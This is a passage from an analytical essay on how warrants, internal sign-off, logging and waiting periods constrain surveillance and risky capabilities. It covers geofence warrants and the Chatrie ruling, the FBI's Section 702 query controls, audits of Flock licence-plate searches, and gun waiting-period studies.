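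The most direct test of whether a warrant rule deters searches would be to count them before and after it takes effect. A drop would probably mean the rule had deterred some, but counts also change for reasons unrelated to judges. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, largely because the agency had cleared a backlog of old cases the year before. A drop may also mean that investigators have switched to another power, such as national security letters, which let the FBI demand customer records from businesses like phone companies and banks without a judge's approval. The FBI made 29,203 requests through these letters in 2025.

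Making warrant applications easier is the same test in reverse. In Utah, applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that online filing and the growth of digital evidence both contributed. If online filing did, the older paperwork had been deterring some applications, but nobody knows whether those applications were weak or just seemed too much trouble.

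Review time alone is a poor test of scrutiny, because a competent judge can quickly approve a routine, well-drafted application. The weak link between an application's length and its review time is more worrying. Judges also spent a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds on refusals but 2 minutes 50 seconds on approvals, which suggests that they expect to approve an application but slow down when something looks wrong.

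A third test is what judges make applicants change. The intelligence court does well on this test, at least by the number of proposals changed. Utah is harder to assess because an officer who resubmits successfully may have added missing evidence, corrected an address or reached a more lenient judge. Keeping the refused drafts would be an easy way to find out which.

The best test of the searches themselves is the hit rate, or how often police find what they said they would. If probable cause means about 45 percent certainty, searches should succeed at least about that often. But near-certain searches could raise the average enough to offset many that had little chance of success, so a better test would examine the warrants that only lenient judges would have signed. De Figueiredo and colleagues are now using Utah's warrant returns to study hit rates.

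In the existing data, some judges approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80 percent. If officers reliably held back their weak cases, even a strict judge would find little to refuse. And if officers avoid strict judges, those judges probably see better applications than average, which makes their refusals stronger evidence that officers submit weak cases. The strict judges may simply be too strict, or their shifts may bring harder cases. But most likely both explanations are partly true, with the chance of refusal keeping out the worst applications and hurried review letting through some that are less obviously bad. Hurried review can also weaken the deterrent, since officers who learn that judges rarely read closely have less reason to hold back a weak application.

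### A warrant for everyone nearby

These tests assume that police have a particular suspect or place to search. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He appeared to be talking on a mobile phone, according to witnesses and camera footage. Police didn't have his name, so they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in an area at a given time.

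The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the three stages. First, Google had to supply anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers would then shorten the list and get two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the area. Finally, they would shorten it again and get names. The magistrate approved all three stages at the start, so the police decided whose data to examine further. They got three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury charged with the robbery.

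The warrant produced a suspect, so it was a success by a simple hit rate, but that measure does not count the bystanders whose phones the police also examined. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that such warrants violate the Fourth Amendment because they do not target a particular person or device.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). The majority rejected the government's arguments that a couple of hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had given it to Google voluntarily. Google's records could place a phone within about 20 metres about every two minutes, and the Court thought users reasonably regard them as their own, like emails or a diary. The Court also repeated an older description of the Fourth Amendment's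 purpose, "to place obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance", which is close to a definition of procedural friction.

The ruling doesn't ban geofence warrants. Police will generally need a warrant, but the Court left a lower court to decide whether the one in this case was reasonable (Bomboy 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Lower courts must also work out how the requirements of probable cause and specific limits apply at each stage (Versus Texas, *Chatrie v United States*). One possibility is to send officers back to the magistrate before each stage, so the magistrate can see how many people are still on the list and why.

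Requiring a warrant did not keep geofence searches rare. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, according to Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s*. Apple, which did not store such data, received 13 in the first half of 2022. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store location history on users' phones instead of centrally, encrypt any backups so that Google could not read them, and by default delete entries after three months instead of eighteen. emptywheel's *Google Kills the Geofence Capability* cites a *Forbes* report that Google meant to make geofence warrants impossible to answer.

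Google's change is a technical barrier, so hurried review cannot weaken it, but it also blocks the search for a kidnapper. Police told Witley of Bloomberg Law that some cases might take longer or go unsolved. Wiretaps show that a judge's permission is of little use once such a barrier exists. In 2025 investigators reported encryption in 525 court-authorised wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

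The barrier is narrower than a ban on location evidence, because police who already have a suspect can seek a warrant for that person's phone. It also covers only one kind of record from one company. Google may still collect locations from searches and other apps, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) points out, and agencies can buy some data they would need a warrant to demand. Google could reverse its decision without asking a court or legislature. For now, the *Chatrie* ruling probably matters most for companies that still hold such records. Versus Texas names Lyft, Snapchat and Uber among the companies that sometimes receive geofence warrants.

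## Sign-off inside an organisation: the FBI's searches of intercepted messages

Sign-off, or approval by a second person inside the same organisation, is usually quicker and cheaper than a warrant, because the approver already knows the work and nobody has to go to court. Its weakness is that the approver has the same employer as the applicant and most of the same aims. An FBI lawyer who refuses a colleague may later have to explain why the bureau missed an attack, whereas a judge loses nothing if an investigation stalls. However, approvers also share the organisation's fear of scandal, which can make them stricter than the law requires.

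More figures exist for the FBI's searches for Americans in a store of intercepted messages than for most examples of sign-off. The recorded number of searches fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, while the FBI added several controls. Sign-off was one of them, but a change to a default setting probably explains more of the fall.

### The messages and the searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad by compelling American communications companies to help. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for this collection, but not the individual targets. The government may not target Americans, but if a target emails someone in Ohio, the government collects that message too. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant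 to its national security investigations. In 2024 these were 3.67 percent of all targets, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

A US-person query searches these messages for an American, for example by name, phone number or email address. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must word the query narrowly enough to avoid bringing up much else. This standard is looser than the one for a warrant, and the American need not be under suspicion. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) has a separate category for searches about victims.

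### One control after another

From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who check the FBI's searches found a growing number that broke the rules. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the Fourth Amendment. The court objected partly because FBI staff, unlike those at the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not have to record why they were searching for an American. The FBI began requiring a reason in 2019, but staff could pick one from a menu, and the violations continued. Over the next two years staff improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

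In the summer of 2021 the FBI began requiring users to opt in to searching the Section 702 messages. Its systems had previously searched them along with other databases unless the user opted out, so that nobody would miss a threat by accident. That June the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch job of 100 or more searches. A batch job runs a list of names under one justification. In the autumn, after the court questioned the menu of reasons, the FBI made staff explain each US-person query in their own words.

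From March 2022, searches for politicians and journalists needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties. An employee who makes a negligent search loses access to the data until they complete new training, and a third such search within two years can end their access permanently. In September 2023 the FBI extended the approval rule to every batch job. It also began requiring staff to give the written reason before running a search, because some had found ways to read the results without giving one.

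In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act turned many of these policies into law and required approval before every US-person query, except where a search might help avert death or serious injury. The act allows a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a query, but the FBI chose to accept only lawyers. The agent sets out the facts on a form and sends it to a lawyer in the field office or at headquarters. If the lawyer agrees, the agent enters the lawyer's name, the date and the reason for the search into the search system. The act also required the Justice Department to audit every US-person query within 180 days, and it banned nearly all searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime.

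| Year to November | US-person queries | Main controls added that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Opting in; lawyer's approval for large batches; reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director's approval for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties; approval for all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every US-person query; full audit |
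| 2025 | 7,413 | |

### What the fall in searches proves

The 2021 figure makes the fall in searches look steeper than it was. A batch job can add thousands of searches to the count, so the count is a poor measure of how many decisions FBI staff made. In the first half of 2021, batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase over 2020. The 2022 figure is 96 percent lower than the 2021 figure, but 86 percent lower than the 2020 figure.

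The opt-in default probably explains much of that drop, because many staff had been searching the Section 702 messages without meaning to. The surveillance court compared a three-month period after the change with one earlier in 2021, and wrote that the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The court may have been too confident, since approval for large batches began at about the same time. But batch jobs continued, with lawyers approving about 50 a quarter for most of 2022, and became rare only during 2023. By that autumn every batch needed approval, but the FBI had also removed the Section 702 messages from the database that offered the batch feature.

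The requirement to get approval for every search came last, after the number of searches had already fallen sharply. The count fell by 51,576, or 90 percent, between 2023 and 2024, but this was less than 2 percent of the total fall since 2021. The 2024 count begins in December 2023, more than four months before the act passed, so the new rule may explain only part of that drop.

FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that the paperwork, the audits and the fear of punishment might be discouraging searches. Some employees called the penalties "FISA jail", although the FBI found negligence in only 6 of the more than 800 cases it decided between June 2023 and November 2024. None of the searchers interviewed admitted being reluctant themselves, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed the causes.

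A fall in searches is an improvement only if the controls removed a larger share of unlawful searches than of lawful ones. In 2022, 3.1 percent of the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed failed the legal standard, compared with 0.7 percent of US-person queries in the year after the act. If those rates held for all US-person queries, the number that failed fell from about 3,700 in 2022 to about 40 in 2024, while the number that passed fell from about 115,700 to about 5,500. Unlawful searches therefore fell by more (99 percent) than lawful ones (95 percent), as they should, but about 30 lawful searches disappeared for each unlawful one. These estimates are rough because the lawyers reviewed only a fraction of the searches in 2022.

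How much that matters depends on what the lost searches would have found. In 2024, 38 percent of US-person queries returned something, even if only a record that a message existed. In 2025 the share was 28 percent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. About 2,100 searches therefore found something in each year, even though the FBI ran 1,895 more searches in 2025. The searches that people skip when a procedure is burdensome may often be the least productive. But an empty result can still be useful, for instance if it suggests that a suspected spy has not been in touch with a foreign target.

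### What the approvers catch

In the year after the act, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 US-person queries, counting repeats. They found that 98.6 percent followed all the rules and 99.3 percent met the legal standard. The share following all the rules has since risen to 98.9 percent, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers*. Of the 68 queries that failed the legal standard, 37 contained typing errors and 13 were broader than the version the approver had seen. Only 18 lacked supporting facts, the problem an approving lawyer is best placed to catch.

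These rates depend on what the FBI records. The Justice Department lawyers work from the FBI's logs and have no direct access to its search systems. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments without rechecking individual searches. The approval step also applies only if the user labels a search as being about an American. Among 10,667 searches labelled as not being about Americans, the lawyers found 64 that were, and 57 of those had no approval. Before the act, one employee used the wrong label to read the results without giving a reason.

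Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, seems to have been a demanding approver. He often asked for more information and sometimes told staff to narrow a request. Some requests waited for weeks or months. He told the inspector general that he had refused several lawful requests, either because the FBI could get the information less intrusively or because of "optics". A judge could hardly refuse a lawful search just because it would look bad. Nobody knows exactly how many requests Abbate refused, because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. It rejected a recommendation to start one, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, though the inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

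This kind of sign-off depends heavily on who holds the post. The act bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but he could approve these searches because he held a career appointment. He declined an interview with the inspector general. One FBI witness said that in his first weeks Bongino seemed to review requests much as Abbate had.

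### A search that the system did not count

In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. A user could select a foreign target's phone number or email address, see a list of people who had been in contact with the target, pick one and read that person's messages. Picking an American from the list had much the same effect as searching for the name. But the software did not treat this as a query, so it required no approval or reason and kept no record that anyone could count or audit.

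The lawyers told the surveillance court promptly but spent months deciding whether using the filter legally counted as a query. They concluded that it did, and the FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then restored it later that year with the usual prompts and logging. The court described the violations in a March 2025 opinion, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) published that September.

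The Justice Department thought that most of these searches would have met the legal standard because each was narrower than the search before it, but narrowing the results can turn a search about a foreigner into a search about an American. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, by writers from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, points out that the counts for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete because they leave out these searches. The size of the gap is unknown. Roughly 2,000 employees searched the messages in the year after the act, and if each had used the filter on an American once a week, they would have made about 100,000 unrecorded searches. There is no evidence that they used it that often, but there are no records to rule it out.

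A similar problem arose in 2026. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites press reports that a court found, in a classified opinion that March, that the FBI was using another such filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. In a June letter to colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that the opinion describes "serious abuses" and that the administration had refused to publish it (Wyden, 2026).

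### Would only a warrant do?

The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be making improper searches on a large scale, but thought one year was too short to show that the improvement would last. In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, were more positive. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) reports that they found the reforms were having their intended effect and the FBI's US-person queries had fallen by about 87 percent. This figure matches the recorded fall from 2023 to 2025, so it leaves out any searches made through the filters. The board had only one member at the time, two short of a quorum, and Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports doubts about its independence.

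The Brennan Center argues that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves and that agents should need a court's permission to read Americans' messages. It also argues, in Just Security, that the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral judge's approval however few searches the FBI makes. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that, under the Fourth Amendment, searching the stored messages is a separate event from collecting them. A trial court then found the searches in that case unconstitutional.

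When the FBI was running 200,000 searches a year, the government said a warrant rule would overwhelm the courts. Most proposed rules would let agents check, before applying for a warrant, whether an American had been in contact with a target. The writers estimate that this would remove the need for a warrant in 62 to 98 percent of cases. At the 2025 number of searches, that leaves between about 150 and 2,800 applications a year, on top of the 257 proposals the surveillance court received in 2025. The added work could be modest, or it could require a much larger court. The writers also think a warrant rule would make agents less timid, because an agent with a weak case would only be refused.

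However, a warrant rule alone would not have exposed the filters. The software did not treat searches made with them as queries, so the approving lawyers never saw those searches, and a judge would not have seen them either. Somebody outside the FBI has to keep checking what its search tools can do, whether lawyers or judges approve the searches.

The dispute is also about how much evidence an agent should need. The audits suggest that few of the recorded searches would fail if judges applied the present standard, unless they read it more strictly than the Justice Department does. But an order for intelligence surveillance currently requires probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. An American under attack by foreign hackers is normally neither, so this requirement would in effect ban searches about victims unless Congress made an exception. The main proposals include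 exceptions for security needs, but their effect would depend largely on how Congress worded them.

### After the law expired

In 2024 an amendment to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress could not agree on another renewal, and Section 702 expired in June 2026. Sledge (2026) explains in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027. The FBI's approval rules are part of procedures that the court reviews each year along with the collection, so they presumably also remain in force until then. The act's requirement to audit every US-person query was due to end by 20 April 2026, but the inspector general had urged the Justice Department to continue the audits.

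The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before the new members arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that one Republican senator described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waited until the new year. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms, and reformers have long wanted a warrant rule. By 20 November Congress had not renewed the law. If the court orders run out before it does, the government will need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for surveillance that Section 702 now covers, even when the target is a foreigner abroad.

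## Logging: records that someone may check

The Justice Department could audit the FBI's searches only because the FBI's software logged most of them. Logging does not itself block misuse, and it deters misuse only to the extent that users expect someone to review the entry, recognise the misuse and punish it.

### The chance of getting caught

Suppose an agency reviews 1 percent of searches, chosen at random. If an officer makes ten improper searches, the chance that a reviewer looks at one or more of them is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. If reviewers recognise misuse half the time, each improper search carries a 0.5 percent risk of detection, and the chance of getting caught over all ten is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9 percent.

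If an officer who got caught would lose a job worth $200,000 to him, the expected penalty for ten searches is about $9,800. If he would only get a verbal reprimand, the expected penalty is almost nothing. When the chance of getting caught is this small, doubling the rate of review, the rate of recognition or the penalty roughly doubles the deterrent, so an agency may as well start with whichever is cheapest to improve.

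Under the same rules, an officer who ran 165 improper searches would have a 56 percent chance of getting caught, and one who ran 600 would have a 95 percent chance. But this assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the misuse. An officer who always enters a convincing case number might fool every reviewer, however many searches they read.

### A warning email in a hospital

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (JAMA Network Open), tested whether employees are less likely to repeat unauthorised access after being told it was noticed. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. On the night they were flagged, the hospital emailed 219 of them to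 say that it had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it and considered unauthorised access a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital waited until the trial was over to discipline all 444.

Four of the warned employees (2 percent) improperly accessed records again, compared with 90 of the unwarned (40 percent). Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses, 313 of them to the same patient's record as before, so most of these employees apparently had a particular person in mind.

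The system logged both groups, so the trial compares a log that nobody seems to read with one that somebody evidently does. It provides less evidence about first offences, because everyone in it had already committed one. It also can't separate the embarrassment of being discovered from the fear of punishment, since anyone who got the email could guess that punishment might follow.

It is unclear whether the trial was randomised. The paper describes the trial as nonrandomised and follows the reporting guideline for such trials, but its methods section says the warned employees were "randomly selected", and the registry entry on MedPath, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists it as randomised. The paper doesn't explain how the selection worked, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The description of the statistical test also mentions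 Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals, presumably left over from another paper. The registry lists Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, as the lead sponsor, and Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies Culbertson as the company's chief executive. Still, ordinary differences between the groups can't easily explain a gap as wide as 2 versus 40 percent. The direction of the result is believable, but another hospital should not count on an effect of that size.

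### What outsiders found in Flock's logs

Flock Safety, an American company, has more than 120,000 cameras that photograph the number plates of passing vehicles, according to Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union. Police in one town can search the cameras of thousands of others without a warrant. The officer gives a reason, and Flock adds the search to the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. A nationwide search therefore leaves entries in thousands of logs, and a journalist may be able to get any one of them through a public-records request.

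The first big disclosure came in May 2025 from the log of one small police department, in Danville, Illinois. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes more than 4,000 searches by state and local police around the country, with reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations). ICE had no contract with Flock, but local officers ran searches for the agency, sometimes as an informal favour. Reason magazine pointed out that Illinois law already prohibited using plate data for immigration enforcement.

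Atlanta's license plate reader log for most of 2025 contained 10.6 million searches by nearly 4,500 agencies, according to ACPC's *Atlanta police searched license plate reader network for immigrants, records show* (2025). Outside agencies had used immigration-related words in 3,383 of them, or about 3 in every 10,000. A random 1 percent sample would have contained only about 34 of these among more than 100,000 entries, while a keyword search of the whole log finds them all.

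EFF found that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped language about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. In Texas, a deputy searched about 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said the search was about her safety. EFF later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of the fetus and consulted prosecutors about charging her.

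All these discoveries depended on officers writing down what they were doing, and many did not. Officers gave only "investigation" as the reason for more than 14 percent of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, or about 1.6 million searches, according to the ACLU. In Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer there repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anyone noticing, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes an officer in Goshen who searched 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk" ("I don't know"). EFF asked departments about such entries and found that they had counselled a few officers at most, according to *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore,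 2026).

If 1,000 of the agencies that received a nationwide search had each checked a random 1 percent of their logs, at least one would almost certainly have seen that search. But a reviewer in Virginia who reads "inv" next to an Indiana officer's search cannot judge the search without calling the officer's agency. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a small department would have to check about 150,000 nationwide searches a week. At 30 seconds each, that would take 1,250 hours, or full-time work for about 31 people.

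Officers also learned from publicity what not to write. The ACLU quotes a text message in which an officer complained of losing access to Flock because somebody using his account may have entered the word "immigration". In late 2025 Flock began steering officers from the free-text box to a menu of reasons. The FBI had done roughly the reverse after the surveillance court questioned its menu. Many officers choose "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026). A menu makes honest entries easier to count, but dishonest officers can use it to find an acceptable answer.

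### The employer and the outsider

Departments had their own logs all along, but some evidently did not read them. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the cameras, lists 197 incidents of misuse or error. The list includes allegations that a Texas officer searched for one plate 165 times over several months, that a Georgia police chief tracked his ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times, and that another Texas officer made more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Even the weak review in the example above would almost certainly have caught that last officer long before he reached 10,000 searches.

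Outsiders brought several cases to light. Reporters at TCPalm, a Florida news site, noticed odd patterns in audit data from the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A Louisiana sheriff fired a deputy after a reporter's inquiry, having determined that the deputy had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years.

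By the summer of 2026, Flock had released a tool that alerts a department to searches that look unusual for that agency. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes dozens of cases in Georgia that led to arrests, resignations or suspensions. Savannah fired six police employees, and its mayor said "the safeguards worked". A supervisor of dispatchers in Conyers had allegedly made more than 30 improper searches between April and July. Such software is much better than random sampling at catching someone who keeps looking up the same plate, but it has little evidence to work from when the misuse is a single search. Marlow objects that nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of violators or 5 percent, because no independent evaluator has tested it.

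Penalties have been uncertain too. The Texas officer accused of 10,000 searches faces 100 felony counts. But in Pinellas County, the state dropped charges against a deputy accused of tracking a woman he had arrested and wanted to date (Meszaros, 2026, *Pinellas deputy faces charges of using Flock cameras to spy on ex-wife*). Prosecutors also declined to charge a St. Petersburg officer accused of looking up a partner (Smith, 2026, *State attorneys won’t prosecute St. Pete officer accused of searching Flock database*). Firing an officer doesn't require a prosecutor, so it may be the more dependable deterrent.

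Employers and outsiders tend to catch different kinds of misuse. A police department that checks its logs can compare a search with the case file, question the officer and fire him. It has good reason to stop an officer from stalking his ex-wife, but it is unlikely to report searches that it approves of. Many of the officers who ran searches for ICE were probably doing what their supervisors wanted, so an internal audit would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders objected because the towns that owned the cameras had often never agreed to that use.

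Outsiders can embarrass a department into reading its own log, even though they can't see the case file or punish anyone. The firings in Georgia followed public outcry at local government meetings.

Neither kind of reader can rely on the username to show who ran a search. The ACLU of Colorado reports that police in Loveland admitted sharing their Flock search portal with a federal agent working for ICE, and the log attributed more than two dozen ICE searches to Loveland's own department.

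### What changed

Flock first responded with a filter that blocked searches of Illinois cameras when the stated reason was illegal there. Marlow says officers soon learned that "investigation", or even "hehehe", would get through. Senator Wyden negotiated a similar filter for Oregon and then called the agreement meaningless. In August 2025, after a state audit, Illinois ordered Flock to cut off federal border officials' direct access, according to *Documented Misuse*, an anonymous campaign timeline. 404 Media reported in *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* that Florida's wildlife police were still searching more than 5,000 camera networks for immigration purposes in January 2026.

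ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026) describes broader changes that Flock announced in August 2026, most of which customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. The audit tool will become compulsory and will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until the department has reviewed them. The log will then be able to block access, as a pharmacy's purchase log can block a sale. Officers will also have to enter a code that ties each search to a case. That should help the department's own auditors, who can check the plate against the case file. It helps outsiders much less because, as the ACLU points out, a case number means little without the file. An officer could also enter the number of an unrelated case.

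Flock is also cutting the standard retention of camera data from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence in a case. This protects people even if nobody reads the log, because officers can't search deleted data. It should hinder the police fairly little, since Flock says about 90 percent of searches are made within a week of the data's collection. But it does little to stop a stalker who wants to know where somebody is today.

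More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026, according to a tracker run by the campaign group DeFlock. They include Lufkin, Texas, where the officer accused of 10,000 searches had worked. Flock says new contracts far outnumber cancellations.

### The log as a risk

Logs contain sensitive information, as do the conversations that AI companies keep to look for misuse. A police search log can reveal whom officers are investigating, and publishing the entry for the Texas woman's plate would have exposed her a second time. Redaction is easy to get wrong. The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026) describes how officials in Alameda, California, blacked out parts of an audit memo, but readers could still copy the text underneath and see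 officers' names and parts of their searches.

In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, number plates and vehicle descriptions from the logs that agencies receive about one another's searches. One police department said this was to protect officers and active investigations, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The danger to them is real, but without those details an outsider can't notice that one officer keeps searching for one car.

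Codes could preserve much of that information. A department could replace each officer's name and each plate with a random code that stays the same throughout the log, and keep the key to itself. A reporter could then see that one officer had searched for one plate 165 times, without learning the officer's name or the plate number, and ask the department to investigate. Someone would still have to check the written reasons for names, and people who know a driver might recognize her from a search at an unusual time. Codes also wouldn't help where a department withholds the reasons altogether. According to *Data update* (Have I Been Flocked?, 2026), El Cajon, California, released more than 16 million log entries in February 2026 with every reason and number plate blacked out.

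## Delay: waiting periods and pauses

A delay denies no one access, so it can reduce harm only through what happens during the wait. A user acting on impulse may change their mind, other people may learn of the plan and object, or the people threatened by the capability may have time to prepare.

### How long is long enough

A delay meant to let an impulse pass has to last longer than the impulse, which could mean minutes or days. The four-minute delay that Ohm and Frankle imagine for identifying a stranger from a photograph is at the short end. This kind of delay is easy to run because nobody else has to do anything, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who plans ahead, such as a man who buys a gun in May to shoot someone in June.

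A delay meant to let others object must give them time to hear of the plan, understand it and step in. The week or more that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally has with a draft application may be enough for lawyers who read such drafts regularly. Scientists judging an unfamiliar experiment may need months. A planner can describe his plan so that it looks harmless, though simply waiting out the delay won't get him past an alert objector. The delay achieves nothing if nobody hears of the plan or if those who do cannot stop it.

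Defenders need time to build a defence and put it in place, which might take days for a software fix and years for a vaccine. A patient attacker can wait out the delay, but the weakness may be gone by then. If a fix takes 60 days, a 30-day delay, the length of the US government's review of AI models, leaves him a month to attack. The delay also has to hold back attackers more than defenders. When the capability is what finds the flaws, defenders who have to wait as long as attackers have little to work on in the meantime, so some AI companies give defenders early access.

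### Waiting for a handgun

Some American states make people wait before collecting a gun they have bought. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for all firearms, and four states had one for certain types, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. State waits ran from 3 to 14 days. The wait is meant mainly to give a suicidal or furious person time to calm down, but it also gives police time to check whether the buyer is acting for someone who is barred from owning a gun.

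*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that firearms accounted for 53 percent of American suicides in 2020. About 90 percent of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, a much higher share than for other common methods. A waiting period can therefore save lives even among people who still attempt suicide without a gun.

*Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared the change in gun deaths in states where a waiting period began or ended between 1970 and 2014 with the change over the same years in states where the law stayed the same. Comparing states at a single moment would be misleading, because states with strict gun laws tend to have fewer guns anyway. The study estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by up to 11 percent. According to MinnPost's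 *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017), this amounts to 750 fewer gun homicides a year in the states with a waiting period, and adopting one in every other state would prevent another 910.

The researchers also looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that from 1994 to 1998 required background checks and a wait of a few days. Gun violence fell in the states the law affected relative to those that were exempt. Congress chose the date, so this result is less likely to reflect states changing their gun laws because crime was already rising or falling. But because the act introduced background checks and the wait together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

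A fall of 17 percent is surprisingly large. It implies that about one gun homicide in six depended on somebody getting a gun from a dealer without delay, although many killers presumably own a gun already or get one from a friend. RAND researchers said in an interview with Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supports their work, that waiting periods mainly affect how people acquire new guns, unlike laws on how owners store, carry or use the guns they have.

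The later *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* used a statistical model to estimate that gun homicides are only 1 percent lower from the fifth year after a waiting period begins. The 95 percent interval ran from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes a 17 percent fall. The best estimate was a 2 percent fall for gun suicides and a 5 percent fall for all gun deaths. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths, so the total should not fall by a larger percentage than either of them. This mismatch suggests that all these estimates are rough.

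The evidence on suicide is more consistent, at least in direction. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which found that gun suicides fell by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, as one would expect if some people nearer the border drove across it to buy guns. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) puts the fall in gun suicides at 12 percent and finds no sign that people switched to other methods. It also reports a fall of 37 percent among white people, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure. White Americans account for most gun suicides, so the overall fall should have been much larger than 12 percent unless deaths rose sharply in other groups.

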